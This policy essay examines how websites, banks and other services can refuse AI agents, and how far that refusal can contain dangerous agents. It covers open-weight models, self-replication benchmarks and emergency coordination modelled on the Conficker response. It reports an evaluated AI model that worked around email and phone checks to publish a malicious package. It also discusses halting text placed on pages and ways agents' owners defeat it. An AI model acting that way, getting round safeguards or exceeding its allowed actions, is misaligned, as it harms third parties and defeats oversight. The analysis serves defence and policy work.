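In 1991 another federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student who had released a program that spread itself across the early internet. Prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had designed his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas an agent's owner may not have expected any unauthorised access. A negligence claim might fit better, because a court would ask whether the owner had taken reasonable care.

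When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no AI company takes part in the shopping. The model's developer receives no screenshots and sends no instructions, so it has an even better defence than Perplexity. A volunteer who publishes free agent software would also be in a stronger position than RMG, provided they don't help users get past blocks. The service would then have only the user left to pursue.

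If the user has an account, the shop knows whom to pursue and can enforce its contract. If a fraudster runs the agent with stolen passwords, the CFAA applies much more clearly, because this is ordinary hacking, but the fraudster is hard to find. Even a successful lawsuit takes months, so a service that wants to stop such an agent today has to block it.

### Do customers have a right to choose their agent?

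People have long sent others to shop for them, and the law often treats what an agent does with permission as the sender's own act. By that reasoning, a customer's right to access a service should extend to software that carries out the customer's instructions. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a related argument in the Perplexity case on behalf of journalists and researchers, whose tools often depend on people voluntarily sharing access to their accounts.

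This argument works well as a defence to an accusation of hacking, but it is much weaker as a basis for demanding service. A shop that lets a customer's assistant carry out the bags can turn away an assistant who frightens other customers, and the customer has no general right to overrule the shop. The Ninth Circuit mentioned consumer choice as a reason to refuse an injunction, but it gave consumers no claim against Amazon.

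Some laws give customers part of such a right. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets customers of the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, authorise another company to receive their data continuously and free of charge. An agent company could use this to look up a customer's past orders. This right does not cover placing new orders, so a customer who wants to buy through an agent still depends largely on the shop's consent.

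### WhatsApp and the limits on a dominant firm

A refusal does more damage when it comes from a service that nearly everyone uses, particularly if that service offers a competing AI product. EU law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and WhatsApp became an early test of how that rule applies to AI assistants.

In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from the interface businesses use to send and receive WhatsApp messages. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer passengers' questions, but a company could not offer an AI assistant as its main service. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant stayed.

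Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for other purposes, and that people could reach rival assistants through app stores and websites. Both points have some merit, but neither explains why Meta's assistant should be the only one available inside the app.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy during the investigation, because it feared serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it intended to order a similar suspension. In March, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months in return for a fee. Neither authority had by then reached a final decision on whether Meta had broken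 the law.

The chatbots in this dispute answered messages and did not operate anyone's WhatsApp account, so the case is only a partial guide to agents that act for users. It does show that authorities can intervene within months, and that a dominant firm may have to justify a rule that excludes its rivals' AI, even on a platform it built. The fee is a further problem because, if set high enough, it would exclude rivals as effectively as a ban.

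European law allows some refusals on security grounds. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app for charging electric cars. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse of a dominant position even if the app could compete without access. But a dominant firm can justify refusing if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity.

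A dominant service could therefore defend blocking one agent that was stealing data much more easily than excluding every rival's agent indefinitely. Its defence would be stronger if it kept evidence of the danger, applied the same standard to its own agent, and lifted the block once the developer had fixed the fault. American courts are more reluctant to make a dominant firm deal with its rivals, so a similar refusal would be easier to defend there.

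## Can refusal reach agents built on open-weight models?

A service can refuse an agent regardless of which model the agent runs on, because the service judges requests, accounts and payments. The refusal stops the agent only if the service detects the agent and the agent can't get what it needs elsewhere.

An accident in 2026 showed that ordinary checks can cause an agent a lot of trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model, Claude Mythos 5, was told that it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do so it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It could not find a free number, and it failed to get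 the money to buy one.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of this incident and three others. Claude spent a quarter of the session, from roughly its 85th action to its 560th, trying email providers or looking for a phone number and money. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour later, after 15 systems had installed it.

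Claude is not an open-weight model, but the email providers and PyPI didn't need to know which model it was to obstruct it. They would have put the same obstacles in front of an agent running on somebody's home computer. Such obstacles can easily fail, though, since one undemanding email provider was enough to get Claude past all the others.

### Which agents a block stops first

Refusal works best on the agents for which it is least needed (the selection problem). Services mostly refuse agents that declare themselves, because these are the easiest to recognise. Many of these agents use a model on its developer's servers, so the developer could stop them without the services' help.

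| Agent | How a service recognises it | Can the model's developer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, model on the developer's servers | By its name or signature | Yes |
| Declared, open-weight model | By its name or signature | No |
| Undeclared, model on the developer's servers | Only by detection | Yes, once the developer learns of it |
| Undeclared, open-weight model | Only by detection | No |

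Refusal adds the most protection when the model's developer can't intervene. Suppose a volunteer runs a declared agent on an open-weight model and goes on holiday, and the agent starts flooding forums with posts. The developer can't stop it and the owner isn't answering, but each forum can block the agent by name. Refusal works very well in this case, but much less well against a fraudster who runs the same model behind an ordinary browser.

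A site can easily overestimate how well its blocks work. If 900 declared and 100 undeclared agents visit, and the site refuses 95% of the declared ones and 20% of the others, it refuses 875 of the 1,000. But if all the dangerous agents are undeclared, it stops only one in five of them, and the 80 undeclared agents that get in look like people in its records.

Blocks can also make the problem worse over time, because an operator who loses access by declaring an agent has a reason to disguise it as an ordinary browser. Sites can reduce this incentive by admitting declared agents that behave well.

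The developer's control over closed models has gaps too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission. The developer can close a reseller's accounts after finding them, but until then it doesn't know who is using the model.

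When an agent runs on an open-weight model, a service's refusal may be the only check left. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Whoever runs the model can also disable any separate monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies other people hold.

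### What a self-run agent needs from others

Some agents might one day run without an owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as one that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human participation. It would need computing power, money, accounts and a way to communicate, all of which other people's services supply.

| Need | Who can refuse | Possible substitutes |
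|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud and hosting companies | Another host, a privately owned computer, or machines the agent has broken into |
| Money | Banks, card companies and payment services | Cryptocurrency, or a person who pays |
| Accounts | Any service that requires sign-up | A less careful service, or a person who lends or sells an account |
| Communication | Email, phone and messaging providers | Another provider |

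Money looks like the hardest of these to replace, because banks check identity and an agent has no legal identity. Qu and colleagues think that such an agent would rely on cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend. They point to companies that already accept it as payment for servers or model use. To buy anything else, the agent would still have to find sellers who accept cryptocurrency.

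To survive, the agent would also have to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is its total cost: running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Refusal affects both sides. A marketplace that turns the agent away reduces its revenue, and every rejected sign-up adds to the cost of failed attempts. Services could therefore make an agent unprofitable without blocking it everywhere.

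An agent can often replace its own tools, but it still has to get through the services its targets use. An agent that wants to defraud Gmail users can switch its own email provider as often as it likes, but its messages still have to get past Gmail's filters. Likewise, an agent that wants to empty accounts at a particular bank has to deal with that bank.

A willing owner is the most complete substitute for all these services, because they can supply a computer, pay the bills and open accounts in their own name. Refusal is therefore much more effective against an agent that nobody is helping.

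### The arithmetic of substitutes

Suppose that *n* services offer the same thing and that each refuses the agent independently with probability *q*. The probability that all of them refuse is *qⁿ*. With 20 services and a refusal probability of 0.9, this is about 0.12, so the agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one service that admits it. To have a 90% chance that all 20 refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.995.

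Refusal is more effective when the agent needs several different things. If it has to complete *m* steps and each is refused with probability *q*, it completes them all with probability (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*. With four steps and a refusal probability of 0.6, this is 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so four mediocre checks that the agent must all pass stop it more reliably than 20 good ones of which it needs to pass only one.

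Both results assume that the services decide independently. Many don't, because they buy the same detection product or sit behind the same edge network. If one shared filter makes the decision for everyone, the agent either passes everywhere or fails everywhere:

| How the services decide | Chance of entering at least one of 20 services (each refuses with probability 0.9) | Chance of completing four necessary steps (each refuses with probability 0.6) |
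|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | 2.6% |
| Even odds of one shared decision or independent ones | 49% | 21% |
| By one shared filter | 10% | 40% |

If an agent needs only one of 20 web hosts, the hosts would do well to share a filter for dangerous agents, so that an agent refused by one is less likely to be accepted by another. If it needs a host, a bank and an email provider, those services would do better to use different detection methods, because an agent that learned to fool a shared filter could get past all three. Even among the web hosts, a person wrongly flagged by a shared filter could lose access to all 20.

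In practice, an agent usually has several providers to choose from at each step. With independent decisions and the same refusal probability of 0.6, its chances improve quickly:

| Services available at each of the four steps | Chance that the agent completes all four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 98% |

Real agents would probably do worse than this, because if ten hosts have refused an agent for the same obvious reason, the eleventh will probably refuse it too. But an owner can remove whole steps by supplying the computer, the money and the means of communication. The agent then faces only one check, and with one service available, its chance of success rises from 2.6% to 40%.

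The number of attempts also matters. If 100 people each released an agent with an independent 2.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 93%. Qu and colleagues similarly conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". They add that even a few such agents could do disproportionate harm if they were hard to shut down and could copy themselves.

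### Agents that copy themselves

Safety researchers call it rogue replication when an agent spreads copies of itself outside anyone's control. According to Qu and colleagues, this succeeds only if the agent starts new copies faster than people shut down existing ones.

Refusal can lower the rate at which agents copy themselves and raise the rate at which hosts shut the copies down. Suppose each copy starts a new one every five days on average, and hosts shut down a tenth of the copies each day. The number of copies then doubles about once a week. If hosts refused half of the orders for new servers and shut down running copies twice as fast, the number would instead halve about once a week. Hosts could achieve this without perfect detection, so the case for refusal is stronger than it looks from the figures for a single agent.

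The AI Security Institute has used a benchmark called RepliBench to measure some of the necessary skills, including passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, the stages at which a bank or host could refuse them, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. The institute warned that its tasks were simplified and thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world at the time.

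Models have since improved at the later stages. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that open-weight models could break into simple test targets and copy themselves onto them, and that the most advanced models succeeded much more often. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Much smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026.

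The small models could run on cheap household devices such as television boxes. An agent that spread this way would not rent servers, so no host or bank could stop it from running by refusing service. Zhou and Freeman expect that its copies might take days to double in number, but they note that it would have no central point where it could be shut off. The owners of the infected devices would have to remove it, and most would not know it was there.

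Copying itself would not give an agent an income, however, and the one long public trial of agents trying to earn a living went badly. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each organised around its own survival. None earned enough to continue once its starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers gave the agents a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of a day's basic income. This was the first money that any of them had earned independently.

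Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on the agents and partly on an internet designed for people, with its sign-up barriers, phone verification and CAPTCHAs. The agents used different models, including one that ran locally. The researchers had to create accounts for them, which suggests that ordinary checks can hold back an agent that nobody helps. But the trial can't show how much of the failure refusals caused, because the agents were also poor at finding useful work. Their models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are also well behind the best now available.

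### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The average gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

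The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data was public, but eight to ten months where it was private. Developers can train a model on material that resembles public questions, so private tests may better show how it handles unfamiliar work.

Services can use this delay to prepare. If a new closed model proves able to pass a bank's identity checks, its developer can restrict it. The bank then has some months to improve the checks before an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, gains the same ability. That is a short time for an institution that takes a year to replace its software.

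The gap should be wider for models that fit on a personal computer. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, which most people have to rent, so a hosting company can still refuse to run them. A person who wants to avoid every host generally has to accept a weaker agent or buy the hardware.

### Text that tells an agent to stop

A website can also try to stop an agent by putting text on the page that tells it to halt. The model reads the page to decide what to do next, and it may follow that instruction. Attackers use the same technique, called prompt injection, to take control of agents with instructions hidden in web pages.

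In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested this by giving agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or writing divisive content. They put one of four texts on the second page that each agent visited. They excluded runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text, and calculated the halt rate as the share of remaining agents that stopped as soon as they read it. For example, if 40 of 100 agents refused on their own and 30 of the other 60 stopped at the text, the halt rate would be 50%.

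They also ran the texts on 250 harmless tasks, using GPT-5.2, to see how much they disrupted legitimate agents:

| Text on the page | Average halt rate | Halt rate for an "uncensored" open-weight model | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79% |
| AutoGuard, wording found by an automated search | 47% | 39% | 22% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46% | 36% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning that cites computer misuse laws | 23% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
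| A string of characters optimised against another model | 4% | 0% | 48% |

AutoGuard stopped the uncensored version of Qwen3.5 in 39% of runs, a surprisingly high rate for a model altered to remove its trained refusals. Lee and colleagues explain that the alteration changed how the model responds to its user's requests but not how it treats text on a page. The legal warning hardly ever worked on this model, probably because the alteration had also removed its tendency to obey the law.

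Averaged over the four texts, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2, a closed model, but 26% for Qwen3.6 and 9% for Gemma 4, which are both open-weight. When the page contained no halting text, Gemma 4 completed 99.5% of the harmful tasks.

An agent's owner can, however, make it ignore such text. Lee and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing agents to disregard any signal to halt. AutoGuard's halt rate fell to 16%, and the handwritten command's fell to 8%. Someone running an open-weight model could go much further by training it to ignore these messages or deleting them from the page before the model reads it. Lee and colleagues tested neither method, but both would probably work better than an instruction.

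Developers of honest agents try to make their models resist prompt injection, because criminals can easily hijack an agent that obeys any text it finds on a page. If the developers succeed, halting text will stop working on their agents too.

The halt rates are also upper limits, because every agent in the experiment received the text. On a real site, an agent might never open the page with the text, or its software might cut the text before it reaches the model.

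Lee and colleagues suggest using halting text only where an agent could do the most harm, such as on payment pages or pages for exporting data in bulk. That would limit disruption for honest agents. The text takes almost no effort to add, so it may be worth trying on a page that permitted agents have no reason to visit. A site shouldn't rely on it, since even the best text failed about half the time against agents whose owners had mostly not tried to resist it.

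### Where refusal has no hold

Refusal works only when an agent requests something, and an agent that breaks into a system doesn't need the owner's agreement. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, its models entered real companies' systems by basic means such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the companies by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither had a chance to refuse.

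Other developers' models have done the same. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by simple methods, such as using exposed login details.

Ordinary security is the main defence against break-ins. The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploiting were new. But organisations may have less time to fix weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

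An agent can also get past a service's checks by paying a person. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. A hired person could open an account, show their face to a camera or collect a parcel, and the service would see a real customer who had passed every check. The person might not know what the account was for. But hiring people slows the agent down and leaves witnesses. It also gives other companies a chance to refuse, because the hiring website can reject the job and a payment company can decline to pay the worker.

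Some services will knowingly accept agents that others refuse, and may do so for the money or because they object in principle to excluding anyone. Refusals elsewhere can help these services find customers. Qu and colleagues argue that account suspensions and policy changes are among the main risks for people who run money-making agents, so these people have a financial reason to depend less on any one platform. A willing service still depends on other companies for its connection and payments. In 2008, for example, network providers cut off the hosting company McColo.

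Finally, an agent that already has the model and material it needs can write software, search stolen documents or draft thousands of fraudulent emails on its owner's computer without contacting anyone. An email provider can still refuse to deliver the emails, which may prevent the fraud. But if the harm comes from what the owner learns from the agent's work, the agent doesn't have to send anything, so no service has a chance to refuse.

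## How could many services refuse agents at once in an emergency?

An agent that needs only one web host or email provider can keep trying until one accepts it. Services could often prevent this by refusing the same agents at the same time. No group of services is known to have done this to AI agents, but internet companies acted together against the Conficker computer worm in 2009. Many of the controls that services would need to refuse agents already exist.

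### How internet companies contained Conficker

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one of the domains to send the computers instructions. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the domains first.

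At first, one company, Support Intelligence, registered about 500 domains a day at its own expense. In late January 2009 it asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, for financial help. ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that run .com and other domain endings met on 3 February, more than ten weeks after the worm appeared. By 12 February the group had secured every domain on the lists for the next ten days, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

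The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day across more than 110 domain endings, most of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach all those registries before the new lists came into use on 1 April. Some contact details on file were wrong, and some registries would not act without a court order. Two domains were left unblocked by mistake in March, which let more machines upgrade to the new version. But on 1 April the group blocked every domain on the list.

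By then, infected computers could also pass updates directly to one another, which no registry could prevent. About seven million computers were still infected that October. The Rendon Group reports that members thought their biggest success was keeping the botnet out of its author's control and their biggest failure was leaving so many computers infected.

Dangerous agents would probably be harder to block than those domains were. The researchers could calculate exactly which domains to refuse, and almost nobody else wanted the random names, although one belonged to Southwest Airlines. Services would have no such list for undeclared agents, and far more than 110 organisations would have to take part.

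### From the alarm to the refusal

Suppose copies of an agent built on an open-weight model are taking over people's accounts and using them to open more accounts. The developer can't stop them, so the services have to. The times below are rough estimates for companies that have prepared.

| Step | Who acts | Plausible time | Missing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | A government agency, or a body the companies have chosen in advance | Hours to days | An agreed threshold, and a body with the authority to declare |
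| Describe the agents | The services hit first, security researchers and the model's developer | Hours for declared agents, days or weeks for others | A shared format and a tested list of contacts |
| Block requests | Edge networks | Minutes to send a rule, hours to check it in stages | Site owners' consent in advance |
| Cancel tokens and disable apps | Software platforms | Minutes, plus an hour or more for some tokens to expire | A reliable record of which apps are agents |
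| Lower sending limits and hold suspicious mail | Email providers | Hours | A way to tell an agent's mail from other automated mail |
| Hold unusual payments and ask customers to confirm them | Banks | Hours with existing checks, weeks for new ones | Clear legal grounds and a quick way to share warnings |

Declaring the emergency may be the slowest step. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The graded warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* are a possible starting point. Level 3 means several incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level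 5 corrective measures no longer work. Services could agree in advance what each would do at each level.

Companies also have to be able to verify that the emergency declaration is genuine. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts how an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A forged emergency order sent to edge networks and banks could do far more damage, so companies would need to exchange cryptographic keys beforehand and check the signature on every order.

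Specifying which agents to refuse is easy if they share a declared name or a signing key. Otherwise, researchers have to find a fingerprint that distinguishes them from people and from harmless agents. Independent researchers published an initial analysis of a new version of the Conficker computer worm within a few weeks of its release, just in time for the effort to block it. The group behind that effort also had to be careful about secrecy, because its mailing list grew to at least 300 people and some members worried that the worm's author was among them.

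An edge network can send a new rule to its servers within minutes, but in most emergencies it would be worth testing the rule for an hour first to avoid an outage like Cloudflare's in November 2025. The network's operator should also ask site owners beforehand whether they accept emergency rules, because asking them during the attack would take too long.

Banks and email providers should get the warning at the same time as edge networks, even if they need longer to act on it. If websites start refusing an agent in the morning and banks don't hear about it until the evening, the agent's operator has all day to move the money.

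Services can do much of this before anyone knows who is behind the agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested how officials might handle such uncertainty. Participants played senior US officials facing a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Their preferred responses differed sharply depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. A bank can hold a suspicious payment in any of these cases.

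Services also need a plan for lifting the emergency restrictions. Gruetzemacher warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to where they started. An open-weight agent can wait on its owner's computer until websites relax their rules. Services could restore access in stages, starting with reading and ending with payments, and watch for the same fingerprint to return.

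### How much to refuse

Services could refuse only certain actions instead of shutting agents out completely. The main options differ greatly in what they would stop and whom they would hurt:

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would miss | Legitimate uses it would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new accounts for agents | Agents that multiply by signing up for services | Agents using existing or stolen accounts | Newly set-up agents, but few existing ones |
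| Agents may read but not act | Posting, sending, ordering and changing settings | Theft of information the agent can read | Shopping, booking, form-filling and customer support |
| No payments by agents | Transfers, and purchases of servers or other services | Harmful posts, fraudulent emails and free services | Paying bills and ordering a firm's supplies |
| No agents at all | Everything done by agents that services recognise | Undeclared agents and those that need no service | All of the above, plus reading pages aloud and repairing networks |

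A freeze on new accounts does the least harm, and it would slow an agent that depends on opening them. But services would struggle to apply the freeze to undeclared agents without making every new customer prove they are a person.

Letting agents read but not act would work well against a language-model worm, which is text that makes an agent copy it into the messages the agent sends, infecting other agents. An agent could still read the worm but couldn't spread it through services that blocked it from writing. Reading can also cause harm, for example if an agent copies a customer's medical records to a server its operator controls.

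The same measure would be hard on some disabled people. Someone who can't use a keyboard or mouse may rely on an agent to order groceries or renew a prescription. If agents could only read, this person could find out what the pharmacy had in stock but not order it. A complete ban could also stop an agent from describing a page to a blind user. Services could exempt agents whose users registered in advance, but those users would have to disclose a disability to keep their access, and an attacker could try to hijack an exempt account. A staffed telephone line would be a useful fallback.

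Firms that rely on agents would also have trouble. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes support agents that use interfaces to do things such as reissue a card or adjust a payment plan. If those interfaces refused agents, customers would have to wait for human staff, and the firm might no longer employ enough of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of agents that respond to technical failures, including one for Microsoft's Azure cloud and others, in a trial by the telecoms company Telstra, that move critical applications to healthy hardware. A ban that covered these agents would remove one way to recover from outages when they were especially likely.

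To limit this harm, it would be better to refuse only the agents that match the shared description, starting with new accounts and payments. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, from escalatory measures, which officials authorise and keep in place until they have verified that it is safe to stop. A one-day freeze on new agent accounts would be a reasonable circuit breaker. A ban on all agents should require a deliberate decision, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

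Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the systems it controls. That is sensible for a data centre running a dangerous model, but less so for a bank or cloud company, where an attacker could cut off every useful agent by compromising the breaker.

Even a complete ban on agents would be far milder than shutting down the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines such a shutdown as a last resort. If the 12 organisations that run the central servers for translating domain names into network addresses all stopped them, most look-ups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably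 not be fully effective.

### A separate entrance for agents

Services could refuse agents much faster if agents already connected separately from people, through what Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. This could be a special programming interface or a block of network addresses reserved for agents. During an incident, a service could close the agent channel and leave the one for people open. It wouldn't have to inspect each visitor, so it would turn away few people by mistake.

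Agents need a reason to use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest setting strict rate limits on the interface for people and looser ones on the agents' channel. They warn that this incentive may not last, because agents that can easily use websites made for people have less need for a special interface. Google's upcoming rule for agents that use Gmail is a step towards making such a channel compulsory.

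A channel would be most useful against a worm, which spreads through ordinary agents whose owners mean no harm. Those owners have no reason to avoid the channel, so closing it could stop most of the infected agents. A fraudster's agent would probably use the human entrance, so closing the channel would not affect it.

### Why a service won't refuse alone

A service that refuses an agent bears the lost business itself, while other people share much of the benefit. Suppose that ten online shops each earn £100 a day from agents' orders. Each shop that refuses agents prevents £300 a day in fraud, and this saving is spread equally across all ten. A shop that refuses alone therefore gives up £100 to save itself £30:

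| Shops that refuse | Daily result for each shop that refuses | Daily result for each shop that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£70 | +£30 |
| 9 | +£170 | +£270 |
| 10 | +£200 | – |

Each of the ten shops would be better off if they all refused agents. But whatever the others do, each shop is £70 better off if it continues to serve agents, so voluntary refusal fails. The shops need a binding agreement, a government order, or compensation for those that refuse.

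If the agents instead need only one shop to commit the fraud, nine refusals achieve nothing and the tenth prevents the whole £3,000. The last shop would gain £300 from refusing and lose £100, so it would refuse if it trusted the other nine to refuse too. A public commitment might then be enough. But if the last shop earned £500 a day from agents, it would keep serving them unless the others paid it to refuse.

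Both versions assume that the shops suffer all the fraud. If most of the victims are people who never deal with these shops, the shops may lose money even if they all refuse agents together. Banks have a stronger motive to refuse when they have to refund their customers' losses.

Support Intelligence was paying to protect everyone else's computers from Conficker. Microsoft, Symantec and others contributed to its costs, and the registries later blocked domains themselves. The companies did this without an order, but they lost little business because few customers wanted the blocked domains. A shop that refused agents, by contrast, would turn away people ready to buy.

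### Joint refusal and competition law

A binding agreement would help with the incentive problem but could break competition law. In the United States, an agreement among competitors to refuse the same party may be an illegal group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that not every joint exclusion is automatically illegal, and considered whether the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. A group that included the largest edge network, marketplace and email provider might well have both. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. As with a refusal by one dominant firm, an agreement to block a specific dangerous agent would be much easier to defend than one that shut out every rival's agent.

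Sharing information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a response. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats, if properly designed, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could circulate a fingerprint and let each service decide how to respond, as email providers do with blocklists. This doesn't solve the incentive problem, because a service can receive the warning and keep serving the agents.

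The Conficker group also faced a contractual obstacle, because ICANN's agreements with registries didn't allow them to block names in this way. ICANN arranged waivers and later created a fast procedure for registries to request one during a security emergency. Competition authorities could offer something similar by reviewing a draft plan for joint refusal before anyone needs it. An informal request from an official during the emergency would not by itself make the services' agreement lawful.

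### Who could order services to refuse

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the US president emergency powers over communications. For wire communication, which the section's text in the U.S. Code treats differently from radio, the president can suspend rules, close facilities or put them under government control, but only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". These powers must end within six months of the end of the war or threat, and Congress can end them earlier. They date from the Second World War, when the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended them in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

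The radio powers have a lower threshold. A proclaimed "public peril or disaster or other national emergency" is enough, so a severe AI incident might qualify. But closing radio stations, which could include mobile phone masts, would cut off people along with agents.

Section 706 is poorly suited to making services refuse agents. It lets the president close a facility or take it over, but it does not mention ordering a website to refuse some visitors and admit others. Courts might not count a shop or a bank as a facility for wire communication. The cause of the incident also matters, because a president could more easily proclaim a threat of war over agents sent by a foreign state than over an agent that nobody controls. A company that disobeys normally faces a fine of at most $5,000, though individuals can also face a year in prison.

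Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers crises that seriously threaten public security or public health. The European Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. It can then require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take effective and proportionate measures against it, and report on the results. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

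The Commission can't use Article 36 to order a specific block, because the company chooses its own measures. It can ask the company to reconsider measures that don't work. The law's preamble, quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists war, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as possible causes of a crisis. It doesn't mention AI, but an agent that endangered public security could meet the definition. The article would let the Commission press a huge marketplace to act against such an agent. It doesn't cover banks, or edge networks that filter traffic for other companies' sites.

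Some governments could act faster. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build its response to AI disasters on its established emergency management system. During the Conficker effort, China quickly blocked every affected domain ending in .cn. Some analysts say it also took over domains that already had owners, without first checking what they were for.

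### Keeping the power narrow

A government that can order services to refuse dangerous agents could also call its critics' software dangerous. Journalists use automated tools to collect public records, and campaigners use them to monitor companies and officials. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, raises a similar worry about section 706, which presidents have rarely if ever used. When the EU was negotiating its crisis power in 2022, Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the proposal could allow "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression".

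A law that allows emergency orders to refuse agents could include several safeguards from Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act as adopted. The Commission has to show that its demands are strictly necessary and proportionate, consider their effect on fundamental rights, publish its decision and report to the board at least monthly. Article 36's three-month limit is too long for an order to refuse agents, though, because a firm that depends on agents could go bankrupt in that time. It would be better to limit the order to three days and allow only a court to renew it.

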